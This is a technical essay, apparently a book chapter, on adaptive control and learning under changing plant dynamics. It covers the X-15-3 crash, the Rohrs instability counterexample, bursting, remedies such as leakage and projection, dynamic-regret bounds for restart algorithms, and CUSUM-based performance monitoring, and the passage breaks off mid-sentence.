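The best-known accident involving an adaptive controller happened before most of this theory was developed. It involved the X-15, an American rocket plane that made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. Two of the three aircraft had fixed-gain stability systems, and the third, the X-15-3, had Honeywell's adaptive MH-96.

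Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, describe how the MH-96 worked. It compared the aircraft's rotation rates with those of a simple reference model and multiplied the difference by a variable gain. A filter picked out any oscillation in the controller's output near 0.5 cycles per second, where instability was likely to appear. The system lowered the gain when this oscillation exceeded a threshold and raised it otherwise. This kept the gain about as high as it could be without causing excessive oscillation. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3, which had the MH-96, at least as highly as the other two X-15s, especially on re-entry.

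On November 15, 1967, an electrical disturbance hit the X-15-3 as it climbed through about 85,000 feet. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, trace it to arcing in the motor drive of an onboard probe. The aircraft drifted off its heading, peaked at 266,000 feet with its nose 15° to the right, and entered a spin at five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet but was then diving upside down. The MH-96 controller went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, which prevented further recovery. The aircraft broke up and Adams died.

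Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight, using radio transcripts to establish the order of events. They modeled the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted to a heading error of about 15°, left its planned path near the peak and spun, and its gain system went into a limit cycle. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that accounted for the actuators' limits, the simulated aircraft survived the same failure.

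This shows one way the accident could have happened. The 80% figure is an assumption, and in their list of events the disturbance degraded control only slightly. They also claimed that a modern controller would have brought every X-15 flight home safely, a strong conclusion to draw from a simulated failure. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), they wrote more cautiously that the interaction between the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

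The accident had other causes. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, found that failures in the electrical, flight-control and instrument systems influenced Adams's decisions, and also blamed the cockpit interface design. The original investigation cited a heavy workload and vertigo, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. The limit cycle began after the spin, so it cannot explain how the aircraft first lost control, but it may explain why Adams could not pull out of the dive.

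### The Rohrs counterexample

*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) describes a failure that anyone could reproduce on a computer. The example starts with about the easiest plant for the theory, dy/dt = −y + 2u, and the reference model dy_m/dt = −3y_m + 3r. The ideal gains are k_r = 1.5 and k_y = −1.

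They then added fast dynamics that the designer had left out, with the transfer function 229/(s² + 30s + 229). These dynamics pass slow signals almost unchanged and have a time constant of about a fifteenth of a second, compared with one second for the plant. They hardly matter when the gains are fixed, since the full loop is stable for any k_y between about −17 and 0.5.

In the simplest of their failures, the command r is zero and a constant disturbance adds 3 to the measured output. The reference model's output stays at zero, so the error equals the measured output, which we can call z. With γ = 1, the update law becomes

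dk_y/dt = −z²

A square is never negative, so k_y can only fall. As it falls, the feedback gets stronger and shrinks the measured output without bringing it to zero. The output settles near z = 3/(1 − 2k_y). Substituting this expression into the update law and integrating shows that k_y takes about 800 seconds to fall from its starting value of −0.65 to the stability limit at −17, while z drops from 1.3 to less than 0.1. An operator watching the error would see the controller keep improving until it began to oscillate out of control.

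A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance remaining in the output, so halving that disturbance quadruples the time.

Disturbances that average to zero can have the same effect. Suppose the error contains a wave a·sin(ωt + φ) and the measured output contains c·sin(ωt). The update law multiplies them, and their product averages ½·a·c·cos φ, which is usually not zero. The gain accumulates this average indefinitely. In a simulation with a command of 2 and a disturbance of 0.5·sin(8t), the output appeared to settle while k_y drifted, and the loop became unstable within ten simulated minutes.

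The command can also destabilize the loop directly. At 16.1 radians per second, the plant and its hidden dynamics together delay a signal by half a cycle, so a correction arrives when it reinforces the error. A command of 0.3 + 1.85·sin(16.1t) made the system unstable within 20 seconds, but a slightly larger wave at 8 radians per second did not.

In an earlier report with the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that existing adaptive algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods unless someone fixed these problems. The 1985 version allowed the algorithms to be used where a backup controller known to be stable, or some other "safety net", could guarantee stability.

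### Bursting

Karl Johan Åström offered a different explanation in a commentary printed with the 1985 paper. A constant command provides enough information to determine only one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two. Many pairs of gains therefore produce the same output, and these pairs form a line. A small disturbance can push the gains along that line until they reach values where the hidden dynamics matter.

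Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) describes a related failure in which an adaptive system runs smoothly for a long time, suddenly oscillates violently, and then settles again.

The one-line plant can do this. Let its actuator strength b be 1, and let the learner estimate b from the change in x at each step, Δx, using

b̂ ← b̂ + 0.1·u·(Δx − b̂·u)

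The learner then sets its gain to k = 1/b̂. During quiet operation the inputs are tiny. If u is 0.01 and a disturbance of −0.006 arrives at the same step, x moves by 0.004, exactly as it would on an undisturbed plant with b = 0.4. If the disturbance keeps matching the input in this way for long enough, the estimate drifts to 0.4 and the gain rises to 2.5. Nothing looks wrong yet. Then the disturbance stops, with the error at 0.01:

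| Step | 0 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error x | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.24 | −0.48 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Estimate b̂ | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The error grows 48-fold before the inputs become large enough to correct the estimate. The burst provides the missing information only until the loop is stable again. The estimate stops near 0.61, well short of the true value, and it could drift back during another quiet period.

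Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, proved that when nothing guarantees enough excitation, some sequence of inputs and disturbances produces large bursts in a wide class of estimators, however small the disturbances are. The worst burst depends on the size of the signals and the width of the parameter range the designer allows. Reducing the disturbance barely reduces the worst burst.

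### Four remedies and their costs

The basic update law is dθ/dt = −γ·e·φ, where θ is a gain and φ is the signal it multiplies. Three of the remedies change this law, and the fourth changes the inputs to the plant.

A *dead zone* switches off learning when the error is small:

dθ/dt = −γ·e·φ if |e| > e₀, and 0 otherwise

In the constant-disturbance example, a threshold of e₀ = 0.5 stops k_y at −2.5, a long way from the limit. A threshold of 0.05 would be useless, because the loop would go unstable before the error became that small. The designer therefore needs a decent bound on the disturbances. The controller also never corrects errors below the threshold. Dead zones give weak protection when the plant itself changes. Tsakalis showed that the true parameters can move during a quiet period without causing any error for the dead zone to act on. The error appears when the inputs pick up again,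 as it did after the worn actuator was repaired.

*Leakage*, or sigma-modification, constantly pulls the gain toward zero:

dθ/dt = −γ·e·φ − σ·θ

With σ = 0.1, k_y in the same example again settles at −2.5, where the pull balances the drift. The designer does not need to know a bound on the disturbance. However, the leak continues even when the gain is right. In quiet conditions, a leak of 0.1 per second removes nearly two-thirds of the gain every ten seconds. If the plant is unstable without feedback, the gain can fall until the plant starts to oscillate, so leakage can itself cause bursts. A designer can reduce this problem by replacing σ·θ with σ·(θ − θ₀), which pulls θ toward a trusted value θ₀.

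*Projection* keeps the parameters inside a set chosen in advance. For a single gain updated in steps of Δ, it means

θ ← min(θ_max, max(θ_min, θ + Δ))

Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, used a smooth form of projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose states the controller can measure. Both learning and any drift continue at full speed inside the set. The designer also has to find a set that contains good gains for every condition and no dangerous ones, and such a set may not exist. For example, the best gain for the worn actuator makes the system unstable after the repair.

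*Persistent excitation* means that the signals keep varying enough to reveal every parameter. Formally, there must be a window length T and a positive number α such that, for every starting time t,

∫ φ(τ)·φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ α·I

where the integral runs from t to t + T, φ is now the vector of all the signals, and I is the identity matrix. The condition rules out any combination of parameters that goes untested for longer than T.

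On the one-line plant, an operator can meet the condition by adding small positive and negative pushes to the input. A disturbance of 0.006 can shift the estimate of b by as much as 0.6 when the pushes are 0.01, but by only 0.06 when they are 0.1. The pushes keep the plant moving, which wastes energy and wears out actuators. Rohrs and colleagues also warned that such probing has to be strong at low frequencies, because a command at 16.1 radians per second destabilized their plant even though it satisfied the usual test for excitation.

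The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum had described this conflict in 1960 as *dual control*. A controller of an uncertain plant has to probe it to learn and be cautious to keep it stable, and more probing usually means less caution. Annaswamy and Fradkov identify this as the trade-off machine learning researchers call exploration and exploitation.

Åström mentioned the simpler option of monitoring the excitation and switching off adaptation when it is too low. He called this an application of the rule "don't fit a model to bad data."

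### What carries over to neural-network policies

Reinforcement learning and adaptive control have long been close. Sutton, Barto and Williams titled a 1992 paper *Reinforcement learning is direct adaptive optimal control*. But very little of the stability theory applies to a typical neural-network policy. The proof for model reference control works because the error depends linearly on the gain errors, which lets the update law cancel the troublesome terms exactly. A deep network's output depends nonlinearly on most of its weights, and a reward measures how well the controller did but not the direction in which its output was wrong.

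Vernade and colleagues recount that researchers extended the proofs to many nonlinear plants in the 1990s, but those methods still require knowing the structure of the plant's equations. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists the stability and safety guarantees for each family of learning methods, and its entry for reinforcement learning without a model of the plant is "none intrinsic". Methods that learn a model can have safety guarantees, but these come from additions such as safety filters.

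The negative results carry over much better, because they mostly concern the data. If a disturbance makes one plant's records identical to another's, a bigger network cannot distinguish the two plants either. A learner with a long memory would be less likely to go wrong after a quiet period, because it could weigh that period against older, more informative records, but it would also be slower to detect a real change.

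Anderson (2005) concluded in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* that a model identified from operating data is valid only for a limited range of controllers. In the Rohrs example, the simple first-order model is accurate enough at k_y = −1. At k_y = −20 it predicts an even faster response, but the real plant is unstable. A simulator trained on records of gentle control could make the same mistake about an aggressive learned policy.

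Some of the remedies have counterparts in machine learning. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare the modified update laws to regularization. L2 regularization, which stabilized the simulated ant, is a form of leakage that pulls the weights toward zero. Elastic weight consolidation, the method for reducing forgetting, is a form of leakage that pulls each weight toward its old value at a different rate. The drawback of leakage also carries over, since a constant pull on the weights can erode a skill that recent data do not exercise.

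Projection is harder to transfer because nobody can say which of a network's possible weights are safe. Engineers can instead limit the policy's actions, or how far an update may change them. Strict persistent excitation is unattainable, since data from a chiller with twenty sensors will not determine the right values of 100,000 weights. But a controller only needs the right behaviour, and Åström's rule is easy to apply to behaviour. For example, the hotel learner could skip its nightly update after a day when the valves hardly moved.

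## How closely can any learner follow a changing system?

Averaging over a longer history makes a learner's estimates less noisy, but more of the data are out of date. Every learning algorithm faces this tradeoff, and theorists have calculated how much reward an algorithm must lose because of it in the worst case. Their results also give a rough guide to how many days of data a controller should learn from.

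### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

Let J(π, E) again be the performance of policy π under conditions E. In round t, which may be a single step or a whole episode, the learner uses policy πₜ under conditions Eₜ, for which the best policy is πₜ*. Its *dynamic regret* over T rounds is

R(T) = Σₜ [J(πₜ*, Eₜ) − J(πₜ, Eₜ)]

An older measure, static regret, compares the learner with the single policy that would have been best over the whole period. This standard can be very easy to meet. When the one-line plant was worn in half its runs and repaired in the rest, the best single gain was about 1.4. A controller fixed at that gain has no static regret, but it earns about 40 fewer points of reward per run, on average, than one that switches between gains of 5 and 1.

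How much regret is reasonable depends on how much the conditions changed. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, introduced the *variation budget*, a cap on the total change over a period. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, apply the idea to Markov decision processes. Leaving out a sum over the steps within each episode, their measure of change is

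V = Σₜ max |rₜ₊₁(s, a) − rₜ(s, a)| + Σₜ max Σₛ′ |pₜ₊₁(s′ | s, a) − pₜ(s′ | s, a)|

where each maximum is over all states s and actions a. Suppose that opening a valve cools a warm room by the next reading with probability 0.9 when the coil is clean and 0.6 when it is dirty. Fouling moves 0.3 of probability from one outcome to the other, so it uses 0.6 of the budget, whether it takes a winter or a night. Cleaning the coil uses another 0.6.

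This definition works for a finite list of states, but temperatures and pressures vary continuously. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) instead adds up the distances between successive functions that describe the plant's dynamics.

### How much history to use

Suppose the learner estimates some quantity between 0 and 1, such as the average reward of an action, from its last W records. Random noise leaves an error of about 1/√W. If the quantity drifts by v per step, the oldest records are out of date by about v·W. Ignoring constants, the total error is

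1/√W + v·W

The first term falls as the window grows and the second rises. They are equal when W = v^(−2/3), and each is then v^(1/3). For a plant that takes a step every five minutes, this gives:

| Drift per step | Best window | Window in time | Each error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One billionth | 1,000,000 steps | 9.5 years | 0.001 |
| One millionth | 10,000 steps | 35 days | 0.01 |
| One thousandth | 100 steps | 8 hours | 0.1 |

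Because the error is proportional to the cube root of the drift rate, halving the error requires a plant that drifts one-eighth as fast. Successive readings from a building resemble each other, so 10,000 of them carry less information than 10,000 independent readings, and the best window is longer than the one in the table.

An engineer who has to guess the drift rate should guess high. Suppose the engineer chooses the 35-day window, which suits a drift of one millionth per step. If the true drift is ten times faster, the two errors add up to 0.11, whereas a window of about a week would give 0.04. If the drift is ten times slower, they add up to 0.011, only slightly more than the 0.009 that a five-month window would give.

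Over T steps, an error of v^(1/3) per step adds up to T·v^(1/3), which equals V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) because the budget is V = v·T. This rate appears throughout the theory. At a drift of one millionth per step, the total error is about 1,050 a year, out of a maximum reward of about 105,000.

Besbes and colleagues proved that if V grows in proportion to T, no learner can make its average regret shrink toward zero. This applies to a plant that wears steadily. However long its controller runs, it doesn't converge on the best policy, because its data always come from when the plant was slightly less worn.

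More informative measurements can reduce the loss. Besbes and colleagues also considered costs that curve upward around their minimum at least as strongly as some parabola. If each measurement gives a noisy reading of the slope, the achievable regret falls to about √(V·T), which is 0.001 per step at a drift of one millionth. If the learner sees only the cost, the regret returns to V^(1/3)·T^(2/3). A reinforcement learner usually sees only the cost. This is a reason to give it a model of the plant, from which it can calculate the slope.

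### Restarting on a schedule

A learner can periodically erase what it knows instead of sliding a window forward. Mao and colleagues' algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state. It starts each entry at the highest total reward the remaining steps could yield, so it favors actions it hasn't tried. As it tries them, their estimates fall toward realistic values, and it adds a bonus to the estimates for actions it has tried only a few times. At the end of each fixed period, it resets the whole table.

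For S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the dynamic regret is at most of order

S^(1/3)·A^(1/3)·V^(1/3)·H·T^(2/3)

apart from logarithmic factors. The period that achieves this grows as v^(−2/3), just like the best window.

Mao and colleagues also proved a lower bound for every algorithm, which differs from the upper bound only in having H^(2/3) in place of H. A simpler case shows where the exponents on V and T come from. Time is divided into segments of W steps, and in each segment one of two actions, chosen at random, is better by a margin of 1/√W. Because of noise, a learner needs about W steps to detect a margin that small, so any learner loses about 1/√W per step, or T/√W in total. Each switch uses about 1/√W of the budget and there are T/W switches, so V = T/W^(3/2). Solving for W and substituting gives a loss of V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) again.

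In simulations of a combination-lock task that changed abruptly and was designed to make exploration hard, RestartQ-UCB earned 1.36 times as much reward as the same algorithm without restarts. It earned 2.52 times as much as a method that restarted but explored by occasionally acting at random. The learner therefore had to explore efficiently after each restart as well as forget old data.

### When nobody knows how fast the plant is changing

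RestartQ-UCB's restart schedule depends on V, but an operator can't know in advance how much a chiller will change next year. Mao and colleagues offer a version that tests different restart rates and more often uses those that yield higher reward. This search adds a regret term of order H^(3/4)·T^(3/4), which grows faster with time than the original bound.

Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, removed this extra loss in most of the settings they studied. Their method, MASTER, runs many copies of an ordinary learning algorithm, scheduled at random for stretches of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. The copy with the shortest scheduled stretch is in control while the others wait. Short runs can reveal large changes quickly, and smaller changes can be detected over longer runs. MASTER restarts everything if rewards fall well below the estimates, or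 if a copy earns much more than the estimated best reward, which suggests that something has improved.

The regret is at most of order √(L·T) or V^(1/3)·T^(2/3), whichever is smaller, where L is the number of stretches with constant conditions. For a five-minute controller, a year with 12 such stretches gives √(L·T) ≈ 1,120, however large the jumps between them. Slow drift that adds up to only about 0.1 over the year gives a similar bound of 1,050. Measured by total reward, a few big repairs can therefore be as easy to follow as continual slight wear.

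The guarantee is much less useful at realistic time scales. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, calculated how long a run must be before MASTER's two tests can trigger a restart. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the gaps the tests measure cannot exceed 1, but the thresholds stay above 1 unless the planned run is at least 1.24 billion steps long. That is nearly 12,000 years at five-minute steps, or about 290 days for a robot making 50 decisions a second. The regret bound exceeds the worst possible regret until 4 × 10¹⁴ steps, or about 250,000 years for the robot.

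On shorter runs, MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random. Gerogiannis and colleagues simulated a simple choice problem with abrupt changes and found that learners that used standard statistical alarms to trigger restarts consistently did better than MASTER.

A learner needs to keep checking options it has stopped using, even when its sensors are precise. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, studied learners that repeatedly choose among A options and see only the result of the one they choose. When noise is low, a learner needs fewer samples to estimate each option, but an unused option may have improved since it was last tried. A controller that stopped using an inefficient pump, for example, cannot learn from its rewards that someone has repaired it. Even without noise, a single learner that tries to match the best rate for every possible budget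 incurs a penalty that grows at least as fast as (T/A)^(1/4), where T is the number of rounds.

### Keeping more of what was learned

A full restart throws away a lot of valid knowledge. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025) tested three alternatives in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*.

A *partial restart* raises each learned value by only as much as the true value could have changed within the budget. Suppose a learned value has settled at 0.6 and its maximum is 5. If the budget allows a change of 0.5, the partial restart raises the value to 1.1 instead of 5. The learner then wastes less time on actions that are almost certainly still bad.

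An *adaptive restart* happens only when relearning seems likely to gain more reward than is lost during it. Suppose learning takes 100 episodes, during which the agent collects a total reward of 30. At its best, it collected 100 over 100 episodes, and now it collects 80. With n blocks of 100 episodes left, continuing would bring in 80n, and restarting would bring in 30 + 100(n − 1) if the agent returns to its best performance. Restarting is better if at least four blocks remain.

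A *selective restart* adjusts only the entries for states and actions that led to the place where a change showed up.

On randomly generated problems with only five states and five actions, partial and adaptive restarts together cut dynamic regret by 74% compared with RestartQ-UCB. On the combination lock with abrupt changes, selective restarts with a different base algorithm cut it by 91%. Each trial ran only five times. Partial restarts still require knowledge of the budget, and adaptive restarts miss changes that create a better option without lowering current rewards.

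Nonaka and colleagues also found that RestartQ-UCB worked best with its failure probability set to 2. No probability can exceed 1, and this setting removes the exploration bonus that the proof relies on. The proof's guarantee therefore does not cover this version, which they used for comparison.

A learner can keep even more if only a small part of the plant changes at a time. Fouling in one cooling coil says nothing about how the other rooms respond. The method of Maity, Modak and Toso (2026), in *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes*, gives every combination of state and action its own memory length, with separate lengths for the reward and for the next state. It works on data divided into periods, within which nothing changes:

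1. Estimate the quantity from the current period, with a margin of error.
2. Add the previous period's records and compute a new estimate and margin.
3. Check whether some single value lies within every margin so far.
4. Continue backward in time until no such value exists, and keep the longest history that passed.

Suppose a learner uses the current period's records to estimate that an average reward lies between 0.40 and 0.60, and adding last month's records narrows the range to between 0.45 and 0.55. If adding the month before gives a range of 0.20 to 0.30, which doesn't overlap the earlier ranges, the learner keeps two months of data for that reward. It may keep two years of data for another reward.

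Maity and colleagues tested this on a simulated problem with 50 states and four actions, averaging 50 runs. When four rewards and four sets of transition probabilities changed between periods, the loss was 28.2% lower than with one memory length shared by the whole model. When only one of each changed, it was 65.2% lower.

This method directly addresses stale replay buffers, but the learner must know when each period begins. The analysis also assumes independent samples that cover every state and action, which a working controller rarely collects.

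### Pausing the updates

Lee, Jin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* that when conditions keep changing, a learner should alternate between updating its policy and holding it fixed while data collection continues, rather than update continuously. Their learner forecasts what action values will be at the start of the next cycle and moves its policy toward that forecast. Updating for the whole cycle may commit the policy to a change before it happens.

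They derived an upper bound on dynamic regret and showed that pausing updates for some time lowers the bound when the environment changes. In a stationary environment, the best pause is zero. The bound adds up environmental change from the start of each phase, so dividing a cycle into an updating phase and a holding phase resets the sum. This lowers the bound whether or not the controller loses less reward, so the proof is weaker support for pausing than it may appear.

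Lee and colleagues ran their experiments on two simulated robots, Swimmer and HalfCheetah, whose rewards changed from episode to episode. Continuous updating did not always give the highest average reward, and the forecasting method beat ordinary soft actor-critic in most cases. But the results varied considerably across 36 settings of the algorithm, and the comparisons with soft actor-critic don't separate the effect of pausing from that of forecasting. The experiments therefore don't show how long a plant's controller should pause between updates. The hotel learner already has a long pause because it updates once a night.

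### The computing cost of a small change

The limits so far come from a shortage of data. In *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) asked how much computation an update takes if the learner is told exactly what changed. They considered the smallest possible change, which moves probability from one next state to another for a single action in a single state. They proved that keeping the optimal value approximately correct through a series of such changes can take time nearly proportional to S·A·H per change, so in the worst case updating may save little over solving the problem from scratch.

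The proof depends on the strong exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture that, roughly, no algorithm can solve the general Boolean satisfiability problem much faster than by trying every combination. The problem is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Papadimitriou and Peng built a decision process in which small changes encode a hard search through collections of sets. An algorithm that could quickly update the decision process's values would also solve the search faster than the hypothesis allows.

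Adapting to a new action is much easier. The time it takes depends on the horizon and the required accuracy, but hardly on the number of states. A new action can raise a state's value but never lower it, so each value needs only a limited number of corrections. Installing a second pump can be this kind of change. Wear is the hard kind because it alters the results of existing actions.

Papadimitriou and Peng present their result as a warning about the worst case. In a real plant, a change in one valve may affect only a few nearby states. A neural network can also generalize across similar states without updating them one by one, but the new values are not guaranteed to be right.

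### What the bounds mean for a real plant

The bounds for RestartQ-UCB assume a table of states small enough to explore thoroughly. The hotel controller observes 21 numbers. Even if each had only three levels, there would be 3²¹, or about 10 billion, states, and the factor S^(1/3) would be 2,187. With a drift of one millionth per step, the regret bound for a year would exceed two million, even ignoring the other factors, although the learner cannot lose more than about 105,000. Under steady drift, the bound and the maximum possible loss both grow in proportion to time, so a longer run would not help.

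In other respects the theory is too pessimistic. It allows any pattern of change within the budget, but wear often follows a trend. A learner that fits a line to its recent records, instead of averaging them, can correct for steady drift and safely use a longer window. In the one-line plant only b changes, so a learner given the form of the equation has to track only one number. The lower bound still applies to a learner with no information about how its plant may change.

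The algorithms also explore without restriction. If RestartQ-UCB chose among gains from 0 to 5 on the one-line plant with b = 1, it would retry the unstable gains above 2 after every restart. Limits on exploration would prevent this but slow learning, and the regret bounds do not account for that delay.

Regret is a total, so it doesn't show how losses are spread over time. A regret of 1,050 over a year could mean losing 1% of the maximum reward at every step, which an operator might never notice. It could also mean three and a half days with no reward and perfect control for the rest of the year. A controller that meets the best possible regret bound can therefore still damage the plant.

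One response is to penalize bad outcomes more heavily. Ding, Jin and Lavaei (2022), in *Non-stationary Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, replace the expected total reward of an episode with

(1/β)·log E[exp(β × total reward)]

When β is negative, poor episodes count for more than good ones. The regret still grows as the one-third power of the budget and the two-thirds power of the number of episodes, but the upper bound gains a factor of e^(|β|·H). With β = −0.1, this factor is about 150 for an episode of 50 five-minute steps and about three trillion for a whole day. Ding and colleagues proved that some exponential growth with episode length is unavoidable. The objective scores only each episode's total reward, so a brief violation in an otherwise good episode may barely lower the controller's score.

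## How can operators tell that performance is degrading?

Operators have to judge performance from noisy measurements. They can't calculate dynamic regret, because nobody knows what reward the best policy would have received at each moment. Instead, they have to distinguish a lasting change from ordinary variation and then find its cause. A week of poor performance could result from cold weather, a worn valve, a bad update or a faulty sensor.

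### What to watch

Operators can monitor the reward, which measures what they want the controller to achieve, but its normal level changes with operating conditions. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a controller's running cost depends on the state of the plant and the disturbances affecting it, so no fixed threshold separates good control from bad.

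Feedback can also hide a fault. If a random disturbance with variance σ² hits the one-line plant at each step, the average squared error settles at

σ² / (1 − (1 − b·k)²)

With k = 1, wear that reduces the actuator's strength b from 1 to 0.8 raises this figure by only 4%, so the reward chart looks almost the same.

In 1989 T. J. Harris proposed a measure of control performance that does not depend on how large the disturbances are. A command takes time to affect the plant, so no controller can cancel what a disturbance does in the meantime. This delay sets a minimum output variance, which engineers can estimate from ordinary operating records if they know the delay. One common form of the *Harris index* divides this minimum by the actual variance. In the one-line plant it equals 1 − (1 − b·k)². On the new plant, the learner with k = 1 scores 1 and the cautious baseline with k = 0.3 scores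 0.51. Once b has fallen to 0.2, the learner scores 0.36.

Mallick and colleagues note that the original index applies only to systems with one input, one output, no constraints and unchanging dynamics. It also doesn't account for energy, so a controller that swings a valve violently to hold a temperature steady can get a perfect score.

Constraint margins, the distances between measurements and their limits, bear directly on safety, but they do not measure wasted energy and can give very little warning. When the learner still had k = 5 after the actuator repair, the margin to the limit of 10 was 9.9, 9.6, 8.4 and then 3.6 on the four steps before the violation. An alarm set to sound when half the margin was gone would have sounded one step before the violation.

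Operators can also run a model that forecasts the next measurements and track its errors, which can rise before the reward falls. But as Mallick and colleagues observe, a model can predict badly in ways that don't matter for control. A model of the plant's dynamics also won't show when the operator's goals have changed. If the system keeps refitting the model to recent data, slow wear may never produce a large error.

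The learner's internal signals include its training losses, the amount of noise in its actions and the number of inactive units in its network. Some changes in these signals, such as the drop in action noise that preceded the collapse of the simulated ant, are signs of trouble in the learning itself. But the signals describe the learner rather than the plant, so losses may be small and steady even when the learner is stuck on a bad policy. An operator who bought the controller from a vendor may also not have access to them.

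Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, propose a signal that needs neither the reward nor access to the learner. It measures how tightly an observation S and action A are linked to the next observation S′:

P = I(S, A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing S and A reduces uncertainty about S′. In 168 trials, the experimenters disturbed a simulated running robot and flagged anything that moved more than three standard deviations from normal. Monitoring P and three related measures caught 89% of the disturbances, with a median delay of 42 windows of data. Monitoring reward caught 44%, with a median delay of 184 windows.

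Hafez and colleagues work for the company that is proposing the measure, and their comparison favours it. With the same three-sigma limit on each signal, monitoring four measures gives more chances of a false alarm than monitoring one. The policy had partly compensated for some of the disturbances that reward monitoring missed, so those disturbances may have caused little degradation in the sense used here. All the policies were frozen. When a learner updates its policy, it changes the link between observations and actions, and that alone could change P.

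### The CUSUM rule

Whatever the signal, the operator needs a rule for deciding when a deviation has lasted too long to be chance. The simplest rule, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when one reading falls more than three standard deviations from the mean. It catches large jumps well but misses a long run of slightly bad readings.

The cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence. Let z(t) be the latest reading, minus its normal mean and divided by its normal standard deviation, and let δ be the size of shift the operator most wants to catch. To detect a rise, calculate

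C(t) = max(0, C(t−1) + z(t) − δ/2)

and raise an alarm when C exceeds a threshold h. To detect a fall, run a second sum with −z in place of z. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains why the rule has these parts. A plain running total would wander further and further from zero even in a healthy process. Subtracting δ/2 pulls it back down, and the reset at zero throws away old evidence that all was well. For a given rate of false alarms, no other rule detects a shift of size δ sooner.

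The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through a simulated process with a standard deviation of 5, whose mean rises from 50 to about 56.5 at the eighth reading. With δ = 1 and h = 5, the sum crosses the threshold at the twelfth:

| Reading | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.50 | 1.95 | 1.89 | 1.86 | 1.14 | 1.43 |
| C | 0.14 | 1.59 | 2.99 | 4.35 | 4.98 | 5.91 |

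No single reading came near three standard deviations, so a Shewhart chart of the same data shows nothing. The chapter also gives the average number of readings each chart needs before it raises an alarm, when it watches for shifts in both directions:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM, δ = 1, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
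| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

An operator who charts one figure a day would take about ten days to detect a shift of one standard deviation, and would get a false alarm about every 15 months. Charting a figure every five minutes cuts the delay to 52 minutes but produces a false alarm every 39 hours. Even with one figure a day, staff would get a false alarm every four or five days if each of the 104 air-handling units in the hotels had its own chart.

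After each intervention, such as putting a new policy live, an operator could start the sum at h/2 instead of zero. This cuts the average delay in detecting a one-sigma shift from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while the interval between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430.

All these figures assume independent readings, but successive readings from a plant are rarely independent. A room that is slightly warm now will probably be slightly warm in five minutes, so one chance fluctuation affects several readings and is counted each time. In an example from Bourazas, a one-sided CUSUM that should run for 200 readings between false alarms runs for only 38 when the correlation between neighbouring readings is 0.5.

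The standard remedy is to predict each reading from the previous one and chart the prediction errors, which are nearly independent. This restores the false-alarm rate but slows detection. If every reading is high by the same amount, the previous reading predicts much of the excess. At a correlation of 0.5, a shift of one standard deviation in the readings becomes a lasting shift of about 0.58 standard deviations in the errors. With δ = 1 and h = 5, the expected detection delay rises from about 10 readings to between 25 and 30.

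A CUSUM alarm is also weak evidence of what happened. In one of Bourazas's examples, doubling the standard deviation of the readings without changing their mean cut the interval between alarms from 200 readings to about 15. The usual estimate of when a change began is the first reading after the sum was last at zero. In the textbook example, that is the second reading, which is six readings too early. Off-the-shelf change detectors failed on the production traces that Hamadanian and colleagues examined.

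### Testing rewards within an episode

Many plants repeat a cycle. A building's reward rises and falls over a day, and some hours are much noisier than others. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, devised a test that makes use of this pattern. They assume a policy that stays fixed, and a set of recorded episodes from a time when it worked well. From these they estimate the average reward at each time step and the covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each step's reward and the correlations between steps. The test then computes a weighted sum of new rewards, with weights

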